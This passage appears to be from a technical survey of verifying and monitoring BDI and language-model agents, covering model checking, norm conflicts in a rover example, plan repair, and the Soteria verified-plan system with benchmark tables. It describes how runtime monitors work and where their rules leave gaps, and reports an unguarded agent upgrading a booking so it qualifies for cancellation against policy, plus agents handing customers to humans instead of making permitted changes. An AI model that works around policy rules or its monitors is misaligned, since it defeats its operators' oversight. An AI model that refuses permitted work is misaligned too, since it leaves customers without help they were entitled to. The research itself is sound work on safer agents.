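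The time this takes depends on the type of goal. With achievement goals, it grows exponentially with the number of agents and the number of goals. An agent drops each goal once it has achieved it, so the checker has to record which goals remain. With one agent and ten goals, each state of the world can become as many as 1,024 states, and with three such agents it can become more than a billion. With reactive maintenance goals, the time is only polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. This is probably because such a goal is active whenever its condition is false, so the checker can tell which goals are active from the state of the world alone.

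Polynomial time can still be long if the model is large. The rover's track from A to B has 28 positions and its battery has 41 possible levels, which gives 1,148 states. Ten further yes-or-no facts, such as whether the hatch is open, raise this to more than a million. Yadav and Sardina also assume that each plan consists of a single action, which limits the logic's use on real programs. They leave subgoals and the interleaving of longer plans for future work. The rover's sampling plan has two subgoals and two actions, so it would need rewriting before the method applied.

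A proof of this kind covers every execution of the model, including rare ones. Neither a monitor nor a set of tests can do this. The proof does not cover anything missing from the model, such as sand.

### How failure handling multiplies the possible behaviours

Checking a plan before execution can guarantee that the agent keeps to its standing goals only if the check covers whatever the agent does after a failure. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how much this involves by counting the possible executions of a goal-plan tree with and without the usual BDI failure handling, in which the agent tries its remaining plans after one fails.

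Take a goal with two plans, each consisting of one action. Without failure handling, the agent can succeed in two ways, one for each plan. With it, the agent can also fail at either plan and then succeed with the other, which makes four. In general, if each of the two plans can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the counts for the goal are:

```
                            successes      failures
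without failure handling    2s             2f
with failure handling       2s + 2fs       2f^2
```

A plan with two subgoals can succeed in as many ways as one subgoal's count multiplied by the other's, so the numbers grow very quickly as the tree gets deeper. These are the results when every goal has two plans, every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals, and plans have one action before, between and after their subgoals:

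| Levels of goals | Successes without failure handling | Successes with it | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 26 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | 614 | About 18 trillion |

The three-level tree has only 21 goals and 62 actions. An ordinary loop-free program of 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths. If an agent handles a failure by posting the same goal again without recording which plans it has tried, as in the jammed scoop example, it has infinitely many possible behaviours.

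Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model against JACK, which produced exactly the predicted 6 executions for a small tree and 162 for a larger one. They also applied it to the 57-goal tree of a workflow system at Daimler. That tree had 294,912 successful executions without failure handling and between about a trillion and 300 quintillion (3 × 10^20) with it, depending on how many actions each plan contained. Ruling out executions with many failures still leaves an unmanageable number. A tree with three levels, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan has about 10^48 successful executions in which at most a tenth of the actions fail.

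Failure handling also makes agents much more reliable. In that tree, if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the agent fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it. This helps with achievement goals but makes violations of a standing goal harder to find, because an agent can succeed at its task and still behave wrongly. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves a goal by turning every light at a junction green. Similarly, a rover that fails to get a sample by scraping and then gets one by drilling has succeeded, even if it no longer has enough charge to go home. Testers would rarely see such a run because it begins with a rare failure.

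Testing is easier than the counts suggest if a tester does not need to try every path. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, used a weaker standard that only requires the tests to take each branch of the program at least once. For the tree with 62 actions, 141 tests are enough, and switching off failure handling barely lowers the number. But he regards this standard as a minimum, and it can miss failures that depend on how much battery charge earlier actions used. One test might drill on a nearly full battery and another might scrape without success. Together they cover both branches, but neither shows that drilling after a failed scrape uses the charge needed for the drive home.

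Model checking is better suited to finding that run, because it can merge executions that end in the same state. If two histories leave the rover at the same place with the same charge and the same plans still to try, the checker has to examine what follows only once. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield considered the approach promising but limited to quite small agent systems, and one of the main efforts to check BDI programs had left out failure handling.

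## When no compliant course of action remains

A shield can stop a bad step, and lookahead can find a better one, but both work only if the agent has an acceptable option left. Suppose the rover is parked ten cells from the depot with 16 units of charge, relaying radio messages for a crew whose vehicle has broken down. No other relay can reach them, and a medic at the base is helping them treat an injury. Relaying uses 1 unit an hour, and the rover uses no power when its radio is off. Rescuers will arrive in 12 hours, and a round trip to the depot takes 6 hours.

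The rover has two standing goals: to keep enough charge for the drive home, and to keep the crew in contact until the rescuers arrive.

| Plan | Contact with the crew | Charge for the drive home |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and relay for 12 hours | Unbroken | Too little after the sixth hour |
| Relay for 6 hours, then drive home | None for the last 6 hours | Just enough |
| Drive home, recharge and come back | None for the first 6 hours | Enough throughout |

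Each plan breaks one of the standing goals, and waiting with the radio on is the same as the first plan. An agent that strictly enforces both goals has no plan it can adopt.

### Keeping the constraint and reducing the task

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, who proposed the lookahead rule for GOAL, consider three responses to a conflict between an achievement goal and a maintenance goal. The agent can do nothing, violate the maintenance goal as briefly as possible, or settle for part of the achievement goal. They choose the third, because maintenance goals often concern limits on time and resources that an agent cannot easily lift. This makes sense only if part of the achievement goal is worth having. If two parcels contain the parts of one closet, for example, delivering only one parcel is useless.

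In one example, a truck has to deliver two parcels that weigh 3 and 2 units, but its load must stay below 4 and it cannot come back for a second trip. The agent's rules let the truck leave only after it has loaded both parcels. With a lookahead of two steps, the agent finds that loading either parcel first leads to an overload, so it cannot start. It then revises its goal.

1. During the lookahead, it records which achievement goal led to each violation. GOAL makes this fairly easy, because the rule for an action usually includes the goal that the action serves.
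2. If every action leads to a violation, it takes the action with the fewest conflicts and weakens the achievement goal behind them, for example by dropping one of several parts joined by "and".
3. It does nothing for one cycle, then searches again with the weaker goal.

The truck gives up one parcel and delivers the other. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest choosing between them by weight and importance, but leave the method for later work.

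If the programmer writes the crew's contact as an achievement goal, the result depends on how finely they divide it. A single goal of "12 hours of contact" has no parts, so the agent can only drop all of it, although the rover could spare 6 units for relaying. With 12 one-hour goals, it can drop six. With 24 half-hour goals, it could drop every other one, and the crew would never wait more than half an hour to speak to the medic. That is probably the best compliant plan, but nothing in the algorithm makes the agent choose it over 6 hours of contact followed by 6 hours of silence.

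If contact is a maintenance goal too, the agent has no achievement goal to revise. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk require maintenance goals to be logically consistent. These two are consistent because both can be true at any given moment, but the rover cannot keep both true for 12 hours. The agent therefore does nothing every cycle, and the outcome depends on the radio's default setting, though nobody has decided which outcome is worse. If the radio stays on, the rover uses up the charge for its drive home. If it switches off, the crew loses contact immediately.

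### Limiting a plan instead of banning it

Some conflicts arise only because the agent rules out too much. An earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck enforced prohibitions by suppressing plans that would violate them. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) instead keeps the plan and limits the values its variables can take.

Their example is a plan for floods, in which the agent isolates an area X, evacuates people from X to Y, and reroutes traffic from X through Z. A norm forbids evacuating anyone to an unsafe area. When the agent learns that areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, it marks the evacuation step with the constraints "Y is not 3" and "Y is not 6", so the plan remains available for every other destination. Obligations, such as a requirement to reroute traffic through a nearby area, add limits in a similar way.

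Before adopting a plan, the agent collects the limits for all of it and tests them together. If it tested each limit just before the step it applies to, it might isolate an area and then discover that it has nowhere to send the people. Marking the plans takes time proportional to the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of norms.

(As printed, the rule for prohibitions fails for ranges. It negates each limit separately, so a ban on areas 3 to 6 becomes "below 3 and above 6", which no area satisfies. The "and" should be "or".)

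This method would help a rover with several possible parking places by excluding only those too far from the depot, but it doesn't help the crew if the relay works from just one place. For such cases, Meneguzzi and colleagues let the agent violate a norm when it can't otherwise achieve a goal.

### Choosing which norm to break

Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, set out this choice in more detail. For each applicable plan and each set of values for its variables, the agent simulates the steps, updates its norms after each one, and counts the norms fulfilled (f) and violated (v). It then adopts the option with the highest score:

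```
utility = base utility + (f * fulfilment weight) - (v * violation weight)
```

In the flood example for this method, area 1 is flooding, and isolating it makes area 2 unsafe. The agent must not evacuate people to an unsafe area, and it must send emergency services from one of areas 2 to 4. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the agent's six options score as follows.

| People go to | Emergency services come from | Evacuation norm | Emergency services norm | Score |
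|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 or 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 or 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

Only one option satisfies both norms. The agent needs the simulation here because the evacuation norm applies to area 2 only after the plan's first step. If it checked only its current beliefs, it would find nothing marking area 2 as unsafe and could send people there.

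If areas 3 and 4 became unavailable, the agent could still evacuate people to area 2, knowingly violating the norm. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. They give the example of rescue vehicles that normally obey traffic norms but may risk breaking them to reach a critically ill survivor.

In the table, evacuating people to an unsafe area scores 0, the same as sending emergency services from slightly too far away, because the formula uses the same violation weight for every norm. To treat one violation as worse than another, a programmer would need to give each norm its own weight.

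Meneguzzi and colleagues report testing the system on a hypothetical evacuation and say that it needed a reasonable amount of computation, but they give no timings or count of violations. They also assume that actions always succeed. The evidence that the method makes good choices therefore comes from the worked example.

The method does not yet support obligations to keep a condition true, but a programmer can write the rover's standing goals as prohibitions on the beliefs "too little charge to get home" and "crew out of contact". Staying for the full 12 hours violates the first prohibition and driving home violates the second, so the agent chooses by base utility. The agent also records a violation only once while the same norm is in force, so switching the radio off for half of every hour would count as badly as 6 hours of silence.

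### Putting a price on each violation

In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) give every goal a value and every norm a penalty. Their agent generates plans that achieve at least one goal. It scores each plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates, then picks the plan with the highest total. If something interrupts the plan, the agent can plan again from the state it has reached, with its current goals and norms.

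In the earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. The penalty is 5 for building a shelter too soon after a shock and 10 for failing to stop the water supply temporarily after detecting poison. The hospital needs water. If the agent could open it only by keeping the water flowing, the hospital would still add 15 to the plan's total, and the agent would supply patients with water it believed to be poisoned. The hospital's value of 25 presumably assumes that the water is safe to drink, and the sum does not account for how much of that value is lost when the water is poisoned. The figures are only illustrative, but the same mistake would be easy to make in a real system.

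In the case of the stranded crew, suppose unbroken contact is worth 25 and running the rover's charge too low to get home carries a penalty of 10. Staying scores 15, so the rover stays. If the programmer had set the penalty at 30, staying would score −5 and the rover would leave.

In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues show how to build such choices into an ordinary BDI program without changing the platform. The programmer turns each norm into a goal with separate plans for conforming, for violating the norm, and for cases where it does not apply. In their example, a commuter needs a ticket to travel by public transport. A ticket costs 1 and the expected cost of a fine is 1.5, but the agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values paying for a public service. It buys a ticket if the factor is 0.5 and travels without one if the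 factor is 2. It can also avoid the choice by driving, if that is cheap enough.

Several of the earlier approaches in the paper's comparison could deliberately violate a norm, but none could add a step to comply with one, such as buying the ticket. This matters because a plan that only lacks a step can seem to require a violation. For the rover, the missing step might be switching the radio off between messages.

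A ban on a condition, such as "too little charge to get home", is harder for Winikoff and colleagues to handle because the agent would have to predict which actions lead to it, and BDI platforms do not normally provide lookahead. They suggest banning the action that produces the condition instead. The rover's norm would then forbid relaying for another hour once the rover has only enough charge left to get home, and the rover would choose at the end of the sixth hour whether to violate the norm.

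### Ranking goals so that some can return

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, rank an agent's goals in a strict order of priority. The agent starts with all the futures it considers possible and works down the list. If any of the remaining futures satisfies the next goal, the agent makes that goal active and keeps only the futures that satisfy it. Otherwise, the goal becomes inactive but stays on the list. The agent repeats the process after every event.

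In their example, an agent has three goals, in order of priority: always be rich, eventually get a PhD, and always be happy. Getting a PhD is incompatible with each of the other two goals, so the agent pursues wealth and happiness. When it goes bankrupt, wealth is no longer possible, so the PhD goal becomes active and the happiness goal becomes inactive.

If the crew's contact ranks above the drive home, the rover stays for all 12 hours and finishes with 4 units. Unlike the PhD, the goal of always having enough charge to get home cannot be resumed later, even if someone tows the rover to the depot and recharges it, because the violation is permanent. The agent has to drop the old goal and adopt a new one that starts from the recharge.

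Khan and Lespérance say their agent has an automatic version of Bratman and colleagues' filter override, and concede that it may waste resources by reconsidering its goals at every step. Reconsidering this often can also waste charge. Suppose the rover hears that another relay is coming, drives three cells towards home, and then hears that the other relay has broken down. Going back brings the detour to 6 units, all the charge it could have spared for the crew.

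*Programming norm-aware agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language that also uses priorities. Its agents commit to plans that achieve the most important goals and obligations by their deadlines and respect the most important prohibitions. According to Winikoff and colleagues, one higher-priority item in N-2APL outweighs any number of lower-priority ones.

### Whether any constraint should be absolute

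The main argument for hard constraints is that even a small error in the weights can make an agent violate a soft constraint. If the penalty for stranding the rover is 45 and each sample is worth 10, the agent will strand the rover to collect five samples, even if its operators would never have agreed to that.

Such errors are more likely to matter when the agent chooses the plan with the highest score. If it compares 20 plans that violate a constraint, and each has an independent 5% chance of being overestimated enough to beat the best compliant plan, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A hard constraint removes all 20 plans before the comparison. It also protects the rover from a false distress call, which could otherwise make any violation look worthwhile.

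The reply is that a hard constraint can forbid the least bad act. Here it would make the rover cut off an injured crew to protect a machine that someone could tow home the next day. The programmer also still has to judge what is most important, but does so in advance, without knowing about the crew.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk mention that utility theory could represent a hard constraint as an infinitely negative utility. This works while the agent has a compliant plan. When every plan breaks a hard constraint, they all have a utility of minus infinity, and the agent cannot tell which is least bad. If the agent weighs probabilities, even a plan with the slightest chance of a violation has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the rover would never leave the depot.

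Ranking the goals avoids some of these problems. If driving home ranks above collecting samples and below the crew's safety, the rover will never strand itself to collect more samples, but it will do so to protect the crew. But the higher goal wins however little is at stake. If the rescuers were due one minute after the rover had to leave for home, it would strand itself to prevent a one-minute gap in communication.

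Hard constraints are safest for prohibitions that the agent can obey by doing nothing, such as not driving into the crew's camp. An agent can obey any number of these at once. Two standing goals that both use charge can always come into conflict, so at least one of them needs an exception. For the rover, it is better to make the exception to the goal of getting home, because the operators can repair that violation later.

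### Who can authorise an exception

The approaches differ in when the agent makes its choice and in who has, in effect, approved it.

| Approach | Before adoption | During execution | Who approves an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the task (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk) | The agent can weaken the task before starting | It can weaken what is left of the task | Nobody can lift the constraint; whoever set the task should approve the reduction |
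| Score each option (Meneguzzi and colleagues) | The agent simulates and scores every option | It keeps to the chosen option until it next selects a plan | Whoever set the weights |
| Price whole plans (Shams and colleagues) | The agent picks the plan with the highest total | It can plan again after an interruption | Whoever set the values and penalties |
| Treat the norm as a goal (Winikoff and colleagues) | The cost of complying or violating affects the choice of plan | The agent decides when it reaches the relevant step | Whoever set the preferences |
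| Rank the goals (Khan and Lespérance) | Lower goals that conflict become inactive | The agent recalculates after every event | Whoever set the order |

Weights, penalties, preferences and rankings all require somebody to approve an exception in advance, without seeing the case. An agent that checks plans before adopting them has time to ask an operator instead. At the start of the 12 hours, it can show the operator the three plans and what each would violate, and the operator might suggest switching the radio off for half of every hour. A monitor that compares only the current charge with the distance home detects the problem after 6 hours, when the rover has no charge to spare and can no longer follow the intermittent schedule without a violation.

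The people giving orders may also disagree. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention two rules for conflicting norms, one favoring the norm from the highest authority and the other favoring the most recent norm, although their own agent uses utility. Favoring the most recent norm would be risky for a standing goal, because anyone entitled to give the rover orders could override the goal by issuing a new order.

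During execution, an operator may have only minutes to respond or may be out of reach. A programmer can write the exception in advance into the property that the monitor enforces, for example "no relaying on the reserve before an operator releases it". The agent must not be able to produce the release itself, or it could authorise its own violations. With this property, the monitor would return a permanent verdict of "satisfied" after the first release and stop checking, so permission given for one crew would apply to every later mission. A safer property gives the release an end: "no relaying on the reserve except between an operator's release and the rescuers' arrival".

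## Agents that check plans and also monitor them

An agent can check a plan before adopting it and also monitor its execution. But if the monitor tests only the next step, the agent may continue even after new information shows that a later step will fail. The rover, for example, would keep driving as long as its next step was harmless.

White, Tate and Rovatsos describe CAMP-BDI ("Capability Aware, Maintaining Plans") in *Improving Plan Execution Robustness through Capability Aware Maintenance of Plans*. Before every step, a CAMP-BDI agent checks the rest of its plan again and repairs it if necessary.

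### Repairing a plan before it fails

For each activity that it can carry out or delegate, a CAMP-BDI agent stores a capability:

```
c(a) = <s, g(a), pre(a), eff(a), conf(a, B)>
```

Here, s is the activity's name and parameters, g(a) the goal it achieves, pre(a) its preconditions and eff(a) all its effects, including side effects. The last item, conf(a, B), is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the activity is to succeed given the beliefs B. The agent needs it because the preconditions exclude only states in which failure is certain. For example, a flooded road violates the preconditions for driving a truck along it, while a slippery road only lowers the confidence.

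The agent then adds these steps to the usual reasoning cycle:

1. After selecting an intention, it goes through the remaining steps in order. It predicts its beliefs at each step by applying the effects of the steps before.
2. It lists each step whose preconditions would be false, or whose confidence would be below a threshold. If several steps of one subplan are in trouble, it combines them into a single repair.
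3. It sorts the list by priority, then by how soon each step is due.
4. It tries to repair the first item. It may insert steps that restore the preconditions, such as sending a bulldozer to clear a blocked road. If that fails, it looks for a replacement with the same effects, then for a new plan for the goal above, and so on up to the top goal.
5. After one successful repair it stops, because the repair may have changed the other problems, and carries out the next step.

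Suppose the battery rover leaves for B with 36 units, enough for the 30-unit round trip. Five cells out, with 31 units left, it learns from an orbiter that rocks near B have added four cells to the route in each direction. It would now reach B with 17 units and need 19 to get home. There is no charger at B and no other way back, so the agent has to replan the whole trip. The rover returns to the depot, having used 10 units, then recharges and sets out again on a trip of 38 units. A shield that forbids outward moves once the charge only just covers the way home would have stopped the rover one cell short of B. It would then have used all 36 units without getting a sample.

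The agent checks only the intention it has selected. Suppose the rover is at A with 28 units and the agent selects the intention for B. The agent finds through the procedure that the rover would be stranded, and can send it via the depot. But the rover still leaves A without its sample, because the agent has not checked what the intention for A needs.

CAMP-BDI also protects the success of plans, which is not quite the same as protecting a standing goal. In the example, the agent notices the problem because the plan includes the drive home, which needs enough charge. If the plan ended at B, the agent would find nothing wrong with it. White and colleagues assume that whatever produces the plans already respects the agent's maintenance goals, and they leave support for such goals within CAMP-BDI to future work.

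The programmer must also decide how to combine the confidence values of single steps into one value for the plan. White and colleagues suggest the minimum or a weighted average. If nine steps have a confidence of 1 and one has 0.1, the minimum is 0.1, but the unweighted average is 0.91, which hides the low-confidence step. Neither figure is the chance that the plan succeeds. If ten independent steps each have a 0.9 chance of success, the minimum and the average are both 0.9, but all ten succeed only about 35% of the time.

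### The logistics experiment

White and colleagues built CAMP-BDI on Jason and tested it in a simulated delivery network. Trucks carried cargo while rain flooded roads, landslips blocked them and some locations became dangerous. Other vehicles could clear roads, secure locations or clean up spills. A failed activity could damage the vehicle, destroy the cargo, or spill it and make the road toxic. The researchers gave each kind of damage the same chance of following a relevant failure, either 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%.

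They compared CAMP-BDI with agents that replanned only after an activity failed, and with agents that could not recover. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 deliveries.

| Chance of damage after a failure | Deliveries, CAMP-BDI | Deliveries, replanning | Deliveries, no recovery | Planner calls per delivery, CAMP-BDI | Planner calls per delivery, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.9% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
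| 40% | 93.3% | 47.9% | 18.3% | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 91.6% | 37.5% | 16.0% | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| 80% | 93.3% | 26.6% | 8.6% | 10.7 | 19.5 |

Much of the difference comes from small improvements in the success rate of single activities. About 99.7% of CAMP-BDI's activities succeeded, against roughly 90% for the other agents when damage was least likely. A delivery took CAMP-BDI about 16 activities. If failures were independent, all 16 would succeed 95% of the time at the higher rate and 19% at the lower one, which is close to the results for CAMP-BDI and for the agents without recovery. Replanning rescued many deliveries when damage was rare, but when it was common the agents were often replanning with a broken truck.

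The table divides planner calls by successful deliveries, which makes CAMP-BDI's planning look lighter than it was. Multiplying by the number of successful deliveries gives roughly 930 to 1,010 planner calls per run for CAMP-BDI and 350 to 520 for replanning. CAMP-BDI always planned more in total, and when failures did little lasting damage, it also planned more per delivery. White and colleagues suggest turning maintenance off for activities whose failure is harmless, by setting their threshold to zero.

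The experiment is good evidence for acting before a failure, but weaker evidence for looking far ahead, because it had no agent that only tested each step's preconditions just before taking it, as a shield would. Such an agent would also have kept its trucks off flooded roads, though it would have detected the flooding later and might have had to backtrack. The experiment also didn't test CAMP-BDI with a method for recovering from the failures it cannot foresee, a combination that White and colleagues recommend.

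### Checking time and computing power

A plan can satisfy all its preconditions and still fail because the agent runs out of time. In *Real-Time BDI Agents*, Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022) give each goal a deadline and a priority, and each action an expected duration. Their agent takes a plan from its library that meets the deadline, or calls a planner to make one. Before starting the plan, it tests the preconditions and whether its processor can finish all active tasks on time.

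While the plan is running, the agent monitors two more kinds of condition. The first must hold throughout an action. The paper calls this a context condition, but it works like the in-conditions of Thangarajah and colleagues. The second should be true when the action ends. If either is false, the agent aborts the plan and reconsiders, which may mean planning again.

In a test with two simulated robots that collect resources, the planner produced a plan that would achieve the goal in 600 time units and meet every deadline. The plan relied on both robots always being able to act at once, but at the fourth step their combined actions would have needed more computation than the processor could supply. The agent therefore rejected the plan before starting it. The plan was valid in the planner's model, which did not include the processor. Traldi and colleagues want to move the processor's limit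 into the planner so that it no longer produces such plans.

In another test, a player added a second robot at time 15, while the first was moving. The agent noticed at time 20, when the move ended, and made a new plan for both robots. The delay was harmless there, but it happened because the prototype responds to outside events only after all the scheduled tasks have finished. For the battery rover, this would bring back the problem of long actions. The prototype also doesn't account for planning time. If the rover has 60 minutes to reach the depot and the drive takes 55, it will arrive late if the planner needs 10 minutes to find the route.

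The paper demonstrates the architecture on scenarios like these and gives no count of missed deadlines with and without each check.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Both of these designs monitor a particular plan, but a monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof about the whole agent program. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses a car's cruise control to show why a proof needs such assumptions. The agent receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Without any assumptions, a model checker has to consider all 16 combinations each time the agent reads its sensors, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible sequences over ten readings.

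Suppose the developers assume that no driver brakes and accelerates at once. This leaves 12 combinations per reading and about 62 billion sequences over ten readings. But if pressing both pedals makes the software fail and the car crash, the proof will still succeed, because it excludes that case.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore use a single formal description of the assumptions to generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the running system. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a simpler language for the description, with three kinds of constraint. A developer can state that the agent perceives one thing only while it perceives another, that one event comes before another, or that an action has a certain effect. One example, for the cruise control, is the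 assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, though many real drivers would soon violate it.

If a violation occurs during testing, the developers correct the description, repeat the proof and test again. After deployment, Ferrando and colleagues would have the system hand control to a human or a failsafe system, or reason again about whether it is safe at that moment.

When an assumption is violated, the proof no longer covers what happens next, though the agent has not necessarily broken a standing goal. The warning helps only if it comes early enough for the agent to respond. For the battery rover in the sand, it would come after the first cell, in plenty of time to turn back. If pressing both pedals crashes the software immediately, the warning comes too late. The failsafe also works only under certain conditions. "Drive home" is a good response to unexpected sand near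 the depot, but not to a rockfall that has closed the only way back.

The monitor reads the agent's actions and the beliefs that come from its sensors. It therefore cannot detect a faulty sensor as long as the sensor's readings fit the assumptions.

An agent can sometimes correct the false assumption itself. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes an agent that keeps a short log of how its recent actions turned out. When an action's failures in the log reach a set limit, the agent replaces the action's description with the outcome it has seen, then calls a planner to patch the affected plans. For example, if an obstacle repeatedly diverts a patrolling robot to waypoint 3 when it tries to move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, the patched plan can go from 0 to 3 and from there to 1. If the failures have different outcomes, the agent gives more weight to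 recent ones. If the robot ends up at waypoint 3 twice and then fails to move twice, the four failures have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the agent chooses "no movement", with a total of 7, over "arrives at waypoint 3", with a total of 3.

Revising a description only after repeated failures works when those failures do little harm. A rover that has to get stuck four times before it revises its description of sand may become permanently stuck before then. After a revision, the developers also need a new proof, since the old one was about different plans. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) similarly say that safety arguments that separate development from operation cannot adapt when the system changes.

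### Soteria: a verified plan for a language model

Designers now combine the two methods in agents that have no BDI interpreter. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a system trained to produce text) decides which software functions, or tools, to call. An airline's agent might have tools for looking up a reservation, cancelling it and paying a refund. Language-model agents usually have instructions in ordinary language instead of a plan library.

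He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give such an agent an explicit plan and then monitor it. A language model first translates the company's policy into formal rules, which people check and correct. One rule for the airline, in plain notation, is:

```
for every call to cancel(R):
    an earlier call to no_flights_flown(R) returned true
```

Each tool also has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees. When a customer makes a request, the system proceeds as follows.

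1. A language model writes a plan as a graph of states. Each transition makes at most one call and may have a condition, such as "booked within the last 24 hours".
2. A program verifier called Dafny works out what must be true in each state, using the conditions and the tools' guarantees.
3. It checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path to an end state obeys all the rules.
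4. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, the agent uses the one that came closest.
5. During execution, a monitor adds each proposed call to the record so far and blocks it if the result would break a rule.

In the paper's example, the model writes a plan that looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within 24 hours and cancels it. Dafny finds a path that cancels the reservation without checking for flights already flown, so the agent rejects the plan before calling any tool.

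Plans can call smaller plans that Dafny has already verified. Each smaller plan then counts as a single tool with a contract, much as summary information stands in for a whole goal-plan tree. This made verification far more reliable, with 65 of 68 plans passing within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write everything out.

He and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring a plan that Dafny has verified. Some rules may remain unproved when the retries run out, and the language model that executes the plan may stray from it. The monitor also checks what tools return against their contracts, and the agent stops if a result violates its tool's contract, because the verification relied on that contract.

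When the monitor blocks a call, Soteria shows the model the remaining steps of the plan, which a safety shield does not do. The plan also covers rules that blocking cannot enforce, such as one requiring the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny checks that every successful path includes this read, and the monitor checks at the end for obligations the agent has not met.

### What the plan adds and what the monitor adds

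He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and other tools. They compared it with two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec (2025) and Agent Behavioral Contracts (2026), and with NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful of the four models.

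| Tasks | Completed, no safeguard | Completed without a violation, no safeguard | Completed without a violation, best other safeguard | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria recorded no violations with any model. On the retail tasks, most of its advantage came from completing the work. When a task required a change, Opus always made the one the customer wanted if it had a plan, but did so only 57% of the time without a safeguard. Without one, it often collected all the right information and then passed the customer to a human.

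He and colleagues conclude that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful. In their Toolathlon results, however, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks with no safeguard and only 18.6% with Soteria.

They also tested two of the smaller models on the airline tasks, adding Soteria's parts one at a time. The table shows these results next to those from the runs without a plan.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success without a violation | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
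|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no monitor | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with smaller plans inside | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |
| AgentSpec, no plan | 50% | 8 | 36% | 14 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts, no plan | 48% | 5 | 26% | 23 |

Plan checking alone left many violations, which supports the decision to add a monitor. Checking raised the success rate by at most 2 percentage points, or one task out of 50. Having some plan to follow helped more, and the monitor helped most.

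The results table has no row for Soteria's monitor without a plan. The nearest substitutes are AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which are different monitors. He and colleagues translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, but the translation presumably lost something, since violations remained. Soteria's monitor might therefore have done nearly as well with an unverified plan, or with none.

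Soteria's advantage over monitoring looked smaller in a repeated test. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run. Soteria cost $0.125 per airline task with this model, compared with $0.032 for AgentSpec, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus on Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

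The perfect safety score is weak evidence that the rules capture the policy, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. A working monitor should bring that count close to zero whether or not the rules are adequate. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, which the policy does not permit. The formal rules for changes and cancellations do not seem to forbid this. One of them accepts any reservation that a lookup shows as business class, so an agent could still cancel if it upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and confirmed that nobody had flown.

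Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, provide a cleaner test of enforcement without a verified plan. Their agent had to carry out the steps of a project when a user asked for them, in the right order and without repeating finished steps. They kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only how the agent learned which steps were done. With a model of 235 billion parameters that did not reason before each turn, the success rates were:

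| How the agent learned the state of the project | Success |
|---|---|
| From the conversation alone | 38% |
| From an accurate checklist | 55% |
| From an instruction at each turn | 84% |
| From the instruction, with a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% |

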